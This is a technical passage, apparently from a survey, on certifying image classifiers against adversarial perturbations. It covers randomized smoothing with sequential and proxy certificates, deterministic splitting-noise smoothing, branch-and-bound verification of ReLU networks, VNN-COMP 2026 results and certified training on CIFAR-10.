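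For a unanimous vote of 100,000, a typical W of 0.5 raises the radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ, and a W of 0.01 raises it to about 4.07σ. In one run out of a thousand, W is below α and the bound is 1, so the radius is unlimited. This variation in the radius removes the sharp drop at the end of certified accuracy curves, where CERTIFY reaches its largest possible radius.

More inputs get larger radii at the same α, but the extra radius comes from an additional random draw, not from new evidence about the network. Two images with identical votes can get different radii, and for inputs near unanimity the procedure now has a nonzero probability of error where it previously had none. Someone who has to defend an individual certificate may prefer the ordinary bound.

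His confidence sequences, which let a program stop sampling as soon as the answer is clear, save much more. One of his two ways of building them is to recompute the Clopper–Pearson bound each time the number of copies doubles, giving the k-th computation an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)). This is the same division of α that makes repeated attempts safe.

The other method uses an imaginary bettor. To test whether p_A could be 0.5, the bettor starts with one dollar and bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if p_A were 0.5. He divides his money between "leading class" and "other" according to the votes so far. If p_A is 0.5, his chance of ever reaching 1,000 dollars is at most one in a thousand, however many votes he bets on. If he reaches 1,000 dollars, the program rules out 0.5. The program tests every possible p_A at once, which takes little computation because the same bets serve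 for all of them.

If every vote goes to the leading class, the bettor has more than 1,000 dollars after the thirteenth vote. A test with a sample size fixed in advance needs ten unanimous votes to rule out 0.5, so being able to check the result after every copy requires three extra copies in this case.

Voráček compared these methods with an earlier one by Horváth and colleagues, which tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 copies and allots a quarter of α to each stage. The table gives the average number of copies needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image can be certified at a given ℓ2 radius, for two trainings of the same kind of network.

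| Network and method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, preset stages | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| First, betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |
| Second, preset stages | 4,150 | 2,266 | 4,760 |
| Second, betting | 2,206 | 1,665 | 3,932 |

The saving ranges from a factor of 1.2 to a factor of 3.7, depending heavily on the network and the radius. The copy counts are all small compared with a fixed 100,000 per image. At an average of 2,169 copies per image, a test set of 500 images takes about 1.1 million network runs instead of 50 million.

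The decision for each image is still wrong with probability at most α, so the union bound and Theorem 6 apply as before. But the user no longer gets the curve of certified accuracy against radius, because the program stops once it has reached a decision for one radius, usually before it has collected enough votes to certify a much larger one.

### A guarantee for the average input

The methods so far give each image its own guarantee and then combine the guarantees. The proxy certificate from Zargarbashi and colleagues guarantees only that errors are rare on average over many inputs, but its certification step takes much less computation.

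The proxy is a simple rule. It adds noise to the picture once, runs the network, and accepts the answer if the network's score for that class is above a threshold λ. The work lies in setting λ beforehand, with a few hundred unlabelled pictures from the same source as the future inputs:

1. Run the full smoothing certificate on each of these n pictures. Accepting a picture that it certifies can't be an error, so only the others matter.
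2. Add noise once to each picture and record the network's score.
3. Choose the lowest λ for which the number of uncertified pictures above it, plus one, is at most a share α_r of n + 1.

The share α_r is smaller than the error rate α that the user wants, because an attacker may move a future picture by up to r and raise its chance of acceptance. The half-space argument from Theorem 1 limits this increase and gives α_r = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ). For α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, α_r is 1.6%, so at most seven uncertified pictures in a set of 500 may pass. At r = 0.5, α_r falls to 0.41%, and the proxy can't accept anything with fewer than 244 pictures.

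If an attacker may alter a future picture by up to r, the probability that the attacker changes the answer and the proxy accepts it is guaranteed to be at most α. This probability is an average over the calibration pictures, the future picture and the noise, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular picture, class or calibration set.

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on 2,048 ImageNet images using Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50, with σ = 0.5 and α = 5%. In the table, "certified" includes images with a wrong label, and "unsupported" gives the images that the proxy accepted but the full procedure didn't certify, as a share of all images.

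| Radius | Full procedure: certified | Full procedure: certified and correct | Proxy: certified | Proxy: certified and correct | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 0.3% |

At a radius of 0.75, the proxy accepted no images, while the full procedure still certified 45.5%. The proxy is therefore useful mainly at small radii. The label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies, so each image takes 51 network runs instead of 2,000.

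A user can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy does not accept an image. At radius 0.14, this certified 72.4% of images with an average of 829 runs. That percentage is slightly higher than with the full certificate alone, because it includes the proxy's unsupported acceptances. At radius 0.5, the average was 1,512 runs, only a quarter fewer than with the full certificate alone.

A more compute-intensive version of the calibration uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image to estimate how often the proxy would accept it. With a larger network and a diffusion denoiser, this raised the certified share at radius 0.5 from 37.5% to 49.8%. The calibration selects λ with one batch of noise and checks it with another, because using the same noise for both would favour thresholds that looked safe by luck. CERTIFY guesses the class from a separate pilot batch for the same reason.

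As with CERTIFY, the error rate per certificate is higher than the rate per input. At radius 0.14, unsupported acceptances are 2.3% of inputs but 4.1% of all acceptances. The error rate also differs widely between classes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, about 12% of the accepted cats and deer lacked support from the full certificate, compared with under 4% of the ships. The error rate varies with the calibration set too. At radius zero with α = 5%, it averaged 5.0% for calibration sets of 100 images, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so many individual sets exceeded the limit. With 500 images, the standard deviation was 0.9 points.

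Zargarbashi and colleagues considered limiting a different quantity, the chance of acceptance among inputs whose answer the attacker has changed. They rejected it because this rate becomes erratic when a robust classifier leaves few such inputs to calibrate on. The drawback of the quantity they chose is that a rule accepting every input would satisfy a 5% limit if attackers could change the answer for only 4% of inputs.

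The guarantee also applies to each query separately. The proxy draws fresh noise for every query, so an attacker who is allowed to resubmit the same altered image can do so until one noise draw gives the result they want, much like the user who reruns CERTIFY until it succeeds.

The authors suggest using the proxy to audit large datasets, monitor robustness or decide which inputs need the full certificate. For those purposes, users often want to know the average error rate. But that rate is a poor substitute for the full certificate where one wrong acceptance could do serious harm, since an attacker will concentrate on the inputs where the proxy is weakest.

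## Smoothing computed exactly, without sampling

Running f on every possible noisy copy would give the exact vote, without sampling. This is impossible with Gaussian noise, which has infinitely many possible values, but Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, designed noise that needs only a few hundred or a few thousand cases. Their method certifies digital images against changes measured in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all the values.

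### Splitting noise

Instead of adding a random number to each value x_i of the picture, the program draws a threshold s_i between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the amount of noise. The threshold splits the range from 0 to 1 into two parts, and the program replaces x_i with the midpoint of the part that contains it. If the threshold is above 1, there is no split and the noisy value is always ½, which carries no information about x_i. (When λ is below ½, the range has several splits at intervals of 2λ, and the same theorem holds.)

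Levine and Feizi state in Theorem 2 that if each threshold is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2λ, then changing the picture by δ changes any class's share of the vote by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), for any base classifier f.

The proof relies on the fact that, for a given set of thresholds, the original and altered pictures become the same noisy picture unless a threshold falls between a value's old and new positions. For value i, a threshold falls there with probability |δ_i|/(2λ). By the union bound, the probability that this happens for at least one value is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). Otherwise, f receives the same input both times and gives the same answer.

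The leading class can lose at most this share of the vote and a rival can gain at most the same amount. So g's answer stays the same as long as

‖δ‖₁ < λ(p_A − p_B).

The proof uses a union bound, so it requires each threshold to be uniform on its own but doesn't require the thresholds to be independent. The program can therefore derive them all from one random number, s_base, by adding a fixed offset v_i for each value and wrapping around at 2λ, which keeps each threshold uniform.

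An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, so the thresholds only need to be placed halfway between neighbouring levels. That leaves 2λ·255 possible values of s_base. Running f once for each of them and counting the votes gives g's vote exactly. If the thresholds were independent, a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, would need (2λ·255)³⁰⁷² runs.

### Two pixels and five cases

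Suppose an image has two pixels with brightness levels from 0 to 4, and the left pixel is 3 and the right pixel is 1. The base classifier f returns "left" if the left pixel is brighter and "right" otherwise. Each pixel's threshold can be 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5. The right pixel's threshold is always two steps ahead of the left pixel's, wrapping from 4.5 back to 0.5.

| Left threshold | Right threshold | Noisy picture | Answer of f |
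|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.25, 1.25 | left |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.75, 1.75 | left |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.25, 2.00 | left |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.75, 2.25 | right |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.00, 0.75 | left |

In the first row, the left pixel lies between 0.5 and 4, so its noisy value is 2.25. The vote is four to one for "left".

Changing one pixel by one level crosses exactly one threshold, so it alters one of the five noisy pictures. At worst the vote becomes three to two and "left" still wins, so the certificate covers every change of one level. It doesn't cover changes of two levels in total, which could make the vote two to three. The formula gives a consistent result. On a scale from 0 to 1, λ is 0.625 and the radius is 0.625 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.375, or one and a half levels.

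No larger certificate would be valid in this example. Lowering the left pixel to 2 and raising the right one to 2 changes the third and fifth rows. Then f outputs "right" in both, so g's output changes.

### Choosing the offsets

Using the same threshold for every value would be simpler, but any threshold above 1 would turn the whole picture grey. Levine and Feizi report noise levels as σ = λ/√3, the standard deviation of uniform noise between −λ and λ. At σ = 3.5, their highest level, 92% of the noisy pictures would be entirely grey. With varied offsets, about 92% of the values in each noisy picture are grey instead, and the rest still carry some information. Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 65.4% of the test pictures correctly from such copies.

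With identical thresholds, the certified radius can also be far too small. If λ is above 1 and the leading class has more than ½ + 1/(2λ) of the vote, more than half of all votes must come from the blank picture alone, so g returns the same answer for every picture, although the formula gives a finite radius.

Levine and Feizi draw the offsets pseudorandomly once, before training, and store the seed with the classifier. Different offsets define a different g, so a certificate applies only to a program that uses the same offsets. When they retrained with two other seeds, the best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 stayed within 0.65 percentage points of each other.

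### Results against sampled noise

The best earlier ℓ1 certificates came from Yang and colleagues in 2020. They added independent uniform noise to each value and estimated the vote from 100,000 noisy copies, after a pilot batch of 64, with α = 0.001. Levine and Feizi reran that method on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and compared it with their own. They also tried both methods with stability training, which teaches a network to give similar outputs on clean and noisy copies. The table gives certified accuracy, which is approximate for the sampled method and exact for splitting noise. Each figure is the best of 15 noise levels, so a row combines results from several classifiers.

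| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 | Radius 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled uniform noise | 70.5% | 58.4% | 43.2% | 26.0% | 17.1% |
| Sampled, stability training | 71.1% | 60.4% | 47.1% | 38.6% | 27.1% |
| Exact splitting noise | 72.3% | 63.1% | 51.3% | 42.7% | 33.6% |
| Exact, stability training | 71.2% | 61.0% | 49.4% | 42.7% | 36.5% |

An ℓ1 radius of 4.0 allows 1,020 brightness levels of change in total, enough to turn four values from black to white. Changing all 3,072 values by one level exceeds the radius, because that change has an ℓ1 length of about 12. The ℓ2 guarantee it implies is also weak, with a radius of only 4/√3072, or about 0.07.

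Certifying a picture takes about 883σ network runs, regardless of the picture's size. That is 441 runs at σ = 0.5 and 3,091 at σ = 3.5. At σ = 3.5, certification took 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture on one graphics card, compared with 13.44 seconds for the sampled method. For the whole test set, that is a little over an hour instead of 37 hours.

On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used a ResNet-50 and the same 500 images as Cohen and colleagues. Exact splitting noise beat sampled uniform noise at all three noise levels they plotted (σ = 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5), with and without stability training.

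Exact counting explains only part of the improvement overall, but most of it on CIFAR-10 at medium noise levels. Levine and Feizi found that at those levels, splitting noise with independent thresholds and ordinary sampling did about as well as uniform noise and worse than the exact version, which has no estimation error. Exact counting also gives the runner-up's share of the vote, so a class that leads 45% to 20% gets a radius of 0.25λ, while the sampled method gives no certificate.

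At high noise levels, most of the gain came from the noise itself. With uniform noise at σ = 3.5, any noisy value between about −5.1 and 6.1 is equally likely whatever the original value was, so the network has to learn to ignore that whole range. With splitting noise, it only has to ignore the value ½. Putting a denoiser in front of the classifier did not close this gap. At the lowest noise level, σ = 0.15, the methods hardly differed, and uniform noise with stability training did slightly better.

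Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, later found formulas that can give even larger ℓ1 certificates without changing the classifier or the noise. The formulas use the fact that an altered picture's pixel values must also lie between 0 and 1.

### What exact evaluation changes

Exact computation requires no estimation, so there is no failure probability α. The program never abstains for lack of samples, a test set of any size needs no correction for false certificates, and rerunning the procedure gives the same result.

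The deployed program can now be g itself. It runs the same list of cases for every query and returns the class with the most votes, breaking ties by a fixed order of the classes. An attacker within the certified radius can neither change the answer nor force an abstention, so the certificate needs no extra margin. However, an ordinary answer takes as many runs as a certificate, which is 3,091 at σ = 3.5, while PREDICT can often answer with 100.

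The certificate still applies to g, not f, and covers only pictures whose values are whole levels. In the two-pixel example, moving a value from 2.49 to 2.51 crosses a threshold, and in a large picture many such small changes could alter most of the cases at almost no ℓ1 distance. Levine and Feizi argue that this restriction hardly matters because an attacker has to save the altered picture in a format that stores whole levels, but it would matter for a program that accepts arbitrary decimal values.

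### Why this fails for Gaussian noise

Sharing one random number among all values works because splitting noise turns nearby pictures into identical ones, which added noise doesn't do. In a counterexample from Levine and Feizi, f answers "yes" if the first of two values exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and the program adds the same random amount to both. The amount cancels out of the difference, so every noisy copy of (0.8, 0.2) gets "yes" and no noisy copy of (0.6, 0.4) does.

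This example uses uniform noise, but the cancellation happens with Gaussian noise too. Theorem 1 would then give an unlimited radius at (0.8, 0.2), which is false. Its proof requires the original and shifted noise clouds to overlap for shifts in every direction, but a cloud that lies along a single line overlaps its shifted copy only when the shift is along that line.

Gaussian noise therefore has to vary separately in every coordinate, and no short list of cases can replace it. Even with two possible noise values per coordinate, a CIFAR-10 picture would have 2³⁰⁷² noisy copies, a number with 925 digits. Levine and Feizi mention a deterministic ℓ2 method by Kao and colleagues whose running time grows exponentially with the number of smoothed dimensions. To keep that number small, the method smooths an internal representation instead of the picture, and it needs another method to bound the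 Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers. Kao and colleagues thought it unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes the Gaussian vote shares as intractable. *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks* (2020) avoids computing them by training a network to output the Gaussian average directly. It reports ℓ2 radii comparable to those from sampling, with less computation per prediction. But Theorem 1 applies to the true average, and training alone doesn't prove how closely the network matches it.

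### Proved bounds on a Gaussian vote

If a program could prove a lower bound on p_A without sampling, σΦ⁻¹(bound) would be a Gaussian smoothing radius with no α.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) computes such bounds by cutting the input space into boxes. For each box, a deterministic verifier tries to prove that the network gives the desired answer everywhere in it, or nowhere. The probability that independent Gaussian noise lands in a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, which are easy to compute. Adding up the probabilities of the boxes with the desired answer gives a lower bound, and subtracting the probabilities of the boxes without it from 1 gives an upper bound. The program keeps splitting the undecided boxes until the two bounds are close enough.

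Computing such probabilities exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Boetius and colleagues, whose instances had between one and eight inputs, point out that this doesn't determine which instances can be solved in practice.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, place the cuts near the network's decision boundary, so that large boxes can cover the rest of the space. They tested Gaussian inputs on two kinds of network:

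- For aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six layers of 50 units, the gap between the bounds ranged from 0.015 to 0.076, after between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes.
- For rocket-landing controllers with nine inputs and five layers of 20 units, the gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.65.

In the best case, they proved that a collision-avoidance network gives a safe output with probability at least 0.9847. If the noise had the same σ in every input, Theorem 1 would give a radius of 2.16σ for the majority vote between "safe" and "unsafe", with no failure probability. They acknowledge that in the worst case the amount of computation still grows steeply with the number of inputs.

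Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, handle image networks by splitting on the network's internal units instead of its inputs. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once a branch of the search fixes the sign of a unit's input, that unit becomes linear, which tightens the linear bounds on the whole network. They tested whether networks keep their correct answer with probability at least 0.95 under Gaussian noise of small variance. Their largest fully connected networks had ten hidden layers of 1,024 units. Within two minutes per problem, the method settled all the test problems for the CIFAR-10 version and 57% for the version trained on handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network with four layers, it settled a third of the problems.

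In theory this method is deterministic, but each branch requires computing the probability that high-dimensional Gaussian noise satisfies several linear inequalities at once. Wang and Tsiotras found this slow, so they estimated the probability by sampling. Their results therefore hold with a confidence level, which is above 99.99% for nearly all problems. PROVEN, an older method in their comparison, uses one linear bound for the entire network. The probability of a single linear inequality has a simple formula, so PROVEN can avoid sampling even with 3,072 inputs. It settled half of the problems for the largest fully connected CIFAR-10 network but only 3% for the hardest convolutional one.

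These results require the small variance. Linear bounds must hold over a region that contains nearly all the noisy copies, and they loosen as that region grows. At σ = 0.5, a box containing 99.9% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image extends more than 2.5 in both directions from each pixel value, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

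## A ReLU network verified by bound propagation and search

Linear bounds were too loose for heavy Gaussian noise, but they work much better in ordinary robustness verification, where the verifier has to cover only a small ball of inputs around a point. For a network with two hidden units, the whole proof is short enough to check by hand.

### Interval bounds

The network takes two numbers and computes the score

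f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5,

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A positive score means "yes". At (1, 0) both units output 1, so the score is 0.5. An attacker may change each number by up to ε, which is an ℓ∞ ball.

Both units have positive inputs near (1, 0), so the x₁ terms cancel and f = 2x₂ + 0.5. This reaches zero at x₂ = −0.25, so the true radius is 0.25.

Interval propagation doesn't account for the cancellation because it computes a lowest and a highest value for each unit, one layer at a time, without tracking how the units depend on each other. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) gives the general rule. If the inputs to a linear layer have midpoints x and half-widths δ, its outputs have midpoints Wx + b and half-widths |W|δ, where W holds the weights, |W| their absolute values, and b the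 constants. The method then applies ReLU to both ends of each interval.

In the example, both sums have midpoint 1 and half-width 2ε. The lowest possible score is therefore at least

(1 − 2ε) − (1 + 2ε) + 0.5 = 0.5 − 4ε,

which is positive only for ε below 0.125, half the true radius. The bound combines the lowest value of the first unit, which needs x₁ = 1 − ε, with the highest value of the second, which needs x₁ = 1 + ε. No input does both.

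The bound is sound, because the true score is never lower, but it is incomplete. It is −0.3 at ε = 0.2 and −0.7 at ε = 0.3, so the verifier can't certify the network at either radius. The network is robust at ε = 0.2, where the true minimum score is 0.1, but not at ε = 0.3, where the input (1, −0.3) has a score of −0.1.

### Replacing the bend with straight lines

Linear bound propagation tracks how each unit depends on the inputs. At (1, 0), with ε below 0.5, both units must be active, so ReLU leaves their values unchanged. The verifier substitutes one formula into the other, and x₁ cancels. The resulting bound, 0.5 − 2ε, is exact up to the full radius of 0.25.

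Verification gets harder when a unit can be either active or inactive within the ball. For the input (0.24, 0) with ε = 0.24, both sums range from −0.24 to 0.72. The true minimum score is 0.02, so the network is robust, but interval propagation gives a lower bound of only 0 − 0.72 + 0.5 = −0.22.

A linear relaxation puts straight lines around the bent graph of ReLU. The formula subtracts the second unit, so it needs an upper line, and the best one over this range is ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75z + 0.18. It adds the first unit, so it needs a lower line, and ReLU(z) ≥ αz is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. (This α is a parameter of the bound and has nothing to do with smoothing's failure probability.) Together they give

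f(x) ≥ (α − 0.75)x₁ + (α + 0.75)x₂ + 0.32.

The lowest value of the right-hand side over the ball is −0.22 for α = 0, −0.10 for α = 1 and −0.04 for α = 0.75. All three are valid bounds, so a verifier can search for the best slope. Here even the best slope gives a bound slightly below zero, which is not enough to verify the network over the ball.

### Branch and bound

The verifier can now split the problem into two cases according to the sign of the second unit's input.

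- If the input is positive or zero, the unit is simply x₁ − x₂. With α = 1 the bound becomes 2x₂ + 0.5, which is at least 0.02.
- If it is negative, the unit outputs 0, and the score is at least 0.5.

Every input in the ball falls under one of the cases, so the proof is complete. Branch and bound keeps splitting undecided cases until every case has a positive bound or the search finds an input with a negative score.

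The order of the splits matters. If the verifier splits on the first unit instead, the case where that unit is active starts with a bound of −0.10, computed without the constraint that x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 there. Subtracting β(x₁ + x₂), for any β ≥ 0, never raises the formula's value at inputs in this case, so the result is still a valid lower bound for them. With β = 0.25, the x₁ terms cancel and the minimum over the ball rises to −0.04. This is still negative, so the case remains undecided and the verifier has to split on the second unit as well.

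The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, is named after these two kinds of parameter. According to its developers' description in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it tunes the slopes for the intermediate and final layers together, computes the bounds on a graphics card, and tightens them with additional constraints called cutting planes. For small networks, it can also pass the problem to a general-purpose integer programming solver.

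A verifier can also split the inputs. At (1, 0) with ε = 0.2, cutting the range of x₁ into five slices raises the crude interval bound to 0.02 in each, which completes the proof. This takes 25 slices at ε = 0.24 and 250 at ε = 0.249, so proofs need many more slices as ε approaches the true radius. Slicing works for a handful of inputs but not for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, so PyRAT, another verifier, splits inputs on small networks and ReLU units on large ones.

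### Why some proofs take so long

If k units are undecided, there are up to 2ᵏ cases. Better bounds can't always avoid this growth. According to Brau and colleagues, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, by relating it to the problem of satisfying logical formulas.

Turning a logical formula into a network shows the connection. Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause "A or B or not C", the unit ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out values in between, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Some input makes all these quantities zero exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A verifier that could quickly determine whether any given network has such an input could therefore quickly determine whether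 any such formula can be satisfied, and so quickly solve every other problem in NP.

This result concerns the worst case. Edoardo Manino used a similar encoding to build a VNN-COMP benchmark from 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables each, and four of the 2026 tools solved all of them.

### What verifiers can now settle

A verifier run can prove the property, find a counterexample (an input inside the ball that the network assigns to a different class), or end in "unknown" or a timeout. A complete verifier would eventually reach a proof or a counterexample, but if it times out, the user learns no more than from an incomplete verifier that returns "unknown".

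VNN-COMP is a yearly contest in which the organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unsettled problem earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers check counterexamples by running the network on them. They don't yet require proofs that another program can check, although this is a long-term goal.

The contest has grown from 8 teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) to 13 ranked tools in 2026. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8.

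Search accounts for many of these proofs. SuperSimple, an intentionally simple entry, tries an attack and then linear bounds with tuned slopes, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. It also ran without a graphics card, so the lack of splitting doesn't explain the whole gap in proofs.

Some entrants used sampling. SobolBox reports a property as proved when extensive sampling and optimisation find no violation, and its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, for use on networks too large for its other methods. A result in the "proved" column is therefore a deterministic proof only if the tool's method is sound.

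The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
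| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, by far the largest network here. But some of those properties let the attacker change only a single pixel, so this result doesn't show that a verifier can certify a network of this size against ordinary ℓ∞ changes. The transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their problems unsettled. ACT, a lower-ranked tool, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose unsound answers. Difficulty depends more on how many units are undecided within the ball, and on the kinds of operation in the network, than on the network's size.

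Cullen and colleagues say the main drawbacks of bound propagation compared with smoothing are that it takes more computation and works with fewer architectures. The range of architectures has widened, since α,β-CROWN also handles sigmoid units, max pooling and transformers. But the benchmark's transformers have only two or three layers, and the designers simplified them further to make verification feasible.

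### Training a network so that proofs succeed

A network can withstand strong attacks and still be nearly impossible to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, and it kept 72.4% accuracy under a strong set of attacks at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. They list its certified accuracy as approximately zero because α,β-CROWN verified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten failures are weak evidence for a figure of zero, since even a true rate of 26% would produce no successes in a random sample of ten about one time in twenty. They still show that proofs are much rarer than the 72.4% accuracy under attack would suggest.

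Certified training changes the network so that simple bounds become tight. For each training image, it computes interval bounds on the scores and uses the loss for the worst combination within those bounds. This loss is an upper limit on the loss that any attacker within the ball could cause. Lowering it pushes the weights towards networks whose robustness can be proved with interval bounds.

Near (1, 0), the one-unit network ReLU(2x₂ + 1) − 0.5 has the same score and true radius as the two-unit network f. But interval propagation gives it a lower bound of 0.5 − 2ε, which certifies the full radius of 0.25, because the two x₁ terms that had to cancel in f are gone.

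Bound propagation thus depends on how a network computes its answer. One VNN-COMP benchmark makes verification harder by rewriting networks so that more of their units are undecided, without changing the function they compute. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 problems, but PyRAT settled only 94. Smoothing uses only the network's answers, so two networks with the same input–output behavior get the same smoothed classifier.

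In practice, loose interval bounds work better for training than tighter bounds. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. However, training on intervals alone constrains the network so strongly that it loses accuracy on clean pictures, so newer methods mix in adversarial training. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the interval loss and the loss on an adversarial example. SABR computes intervals only for a smaller box around an adversarial example. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, replaces the adversarial part with a term that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained one.

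These mixed losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss. This doesn't weaken the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished network regardless of its training.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The standard CIFAR-10 tests allow an attacker to change each pixel value by up to 2 or 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. The MTL-IBP networks come from a VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark, and the interval-only figures come from Kaulen and colleagues, who retuned that method.

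| Method | 2/255: clean, certified | 8/255: clean, certified |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 69.2%, 56.0% | 51.0%, 35.4% |
| MTL-IBP | 83.5%, 66.0% | 57.2%, 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2%, 65.1% | 53.7%, 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7%, 56.9% | 54.8%, 40.4% |

At 2/255, the mixed methods gain about ten percentage points of certified accuracy over intervals alone, and at least as much clean accuracy. At 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly improved. AD-CERT's half-point lead over plain intervals is about as large as the variation Kaulen and colleagues found between training runs with different random seeds.

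SortNet does better at 8/255 because it isn't a ReLU network. Its design guarantees that no score can change by more than the largest change to an input value, so verifying it requires no search. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls such Lipschitz-based methods the unquestioned state of the art at this radius.

Accuracy on new pictures is probably lower than published figures suggest, because the networks were partly selected for doing well on the 10,000 test pictures. Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test set, and they did the same to stay comparable with earlier work. When they chose the settings on separate pictures instead, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method. This selection does not affect the proofs.

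### Adding up the proofs

The MTL-IBP network for 2/255 has 6,604 certified images. If the verifier is sound and its arithmetic and software have no faults, all 6,604 proofs are true together, and the user doesn't need to correct for the number of proofs. The user may also rerun a failed case with more time or a different verifier, and keep any proof it produces.

Timeouts cause a different kind of uncertainty. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per picture, timed out on 658 of the 10,000 pictures for this network, so the network's true share of correct and robust pictures is between 66.0% and 72.6%. A wider version of the same network has a certified accuracy of 60.3%, but with 1,433 timeouts its true share could be as high as 74.6%. The wider network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

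At 8/255 the timeouts are only 1.3%, so the range is narrow. These ranges don't shrink at a predictable rate with more computation, unlike the margin from a finite sample of noise. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 didn't change their comparison of the best CIFAR-10 networks. The shorter limit reduced the total verification time for the MTL-IBP networks from 1,311 hours to 208.

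### Why the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 figures don't line up

The deterministic results above use ℓ∞ balls, while Gaussian smoothing gives ℓ2 balls, so a radius of 0.5 in one table can't be compared directly with 2/255 in the other. If an attacker changes all d input values by ε, the change has ℓ2 length ε√d, so an ℓ2 certificate needs at least that radius to cover the whole ℓ∞ ball. CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072, which makes √d about 55.4, so the ℓ2 radius needed is about 0.43 for 2/255 and 1.74 for 8/255.

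Conversion in the other direction is even less favourable. An ℓ∞ certificate of 2/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255, or about 0.008, because an attacker could use the whole ℓ2 distance on one value. An ℓ2 distance of 0.43 would allow a change of about 110 brightness levels in that value, which the ℓ∞ certificate doesn't cover.

Both conversions give valid radii, but these can be much smaller than the true radius. In the two-unit network at (1, 0), the nearest input that changes the answer lies straight down, so the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii are both 0.25. Converting the ℓ2 radius guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.25/√2 ≈ 0.18.

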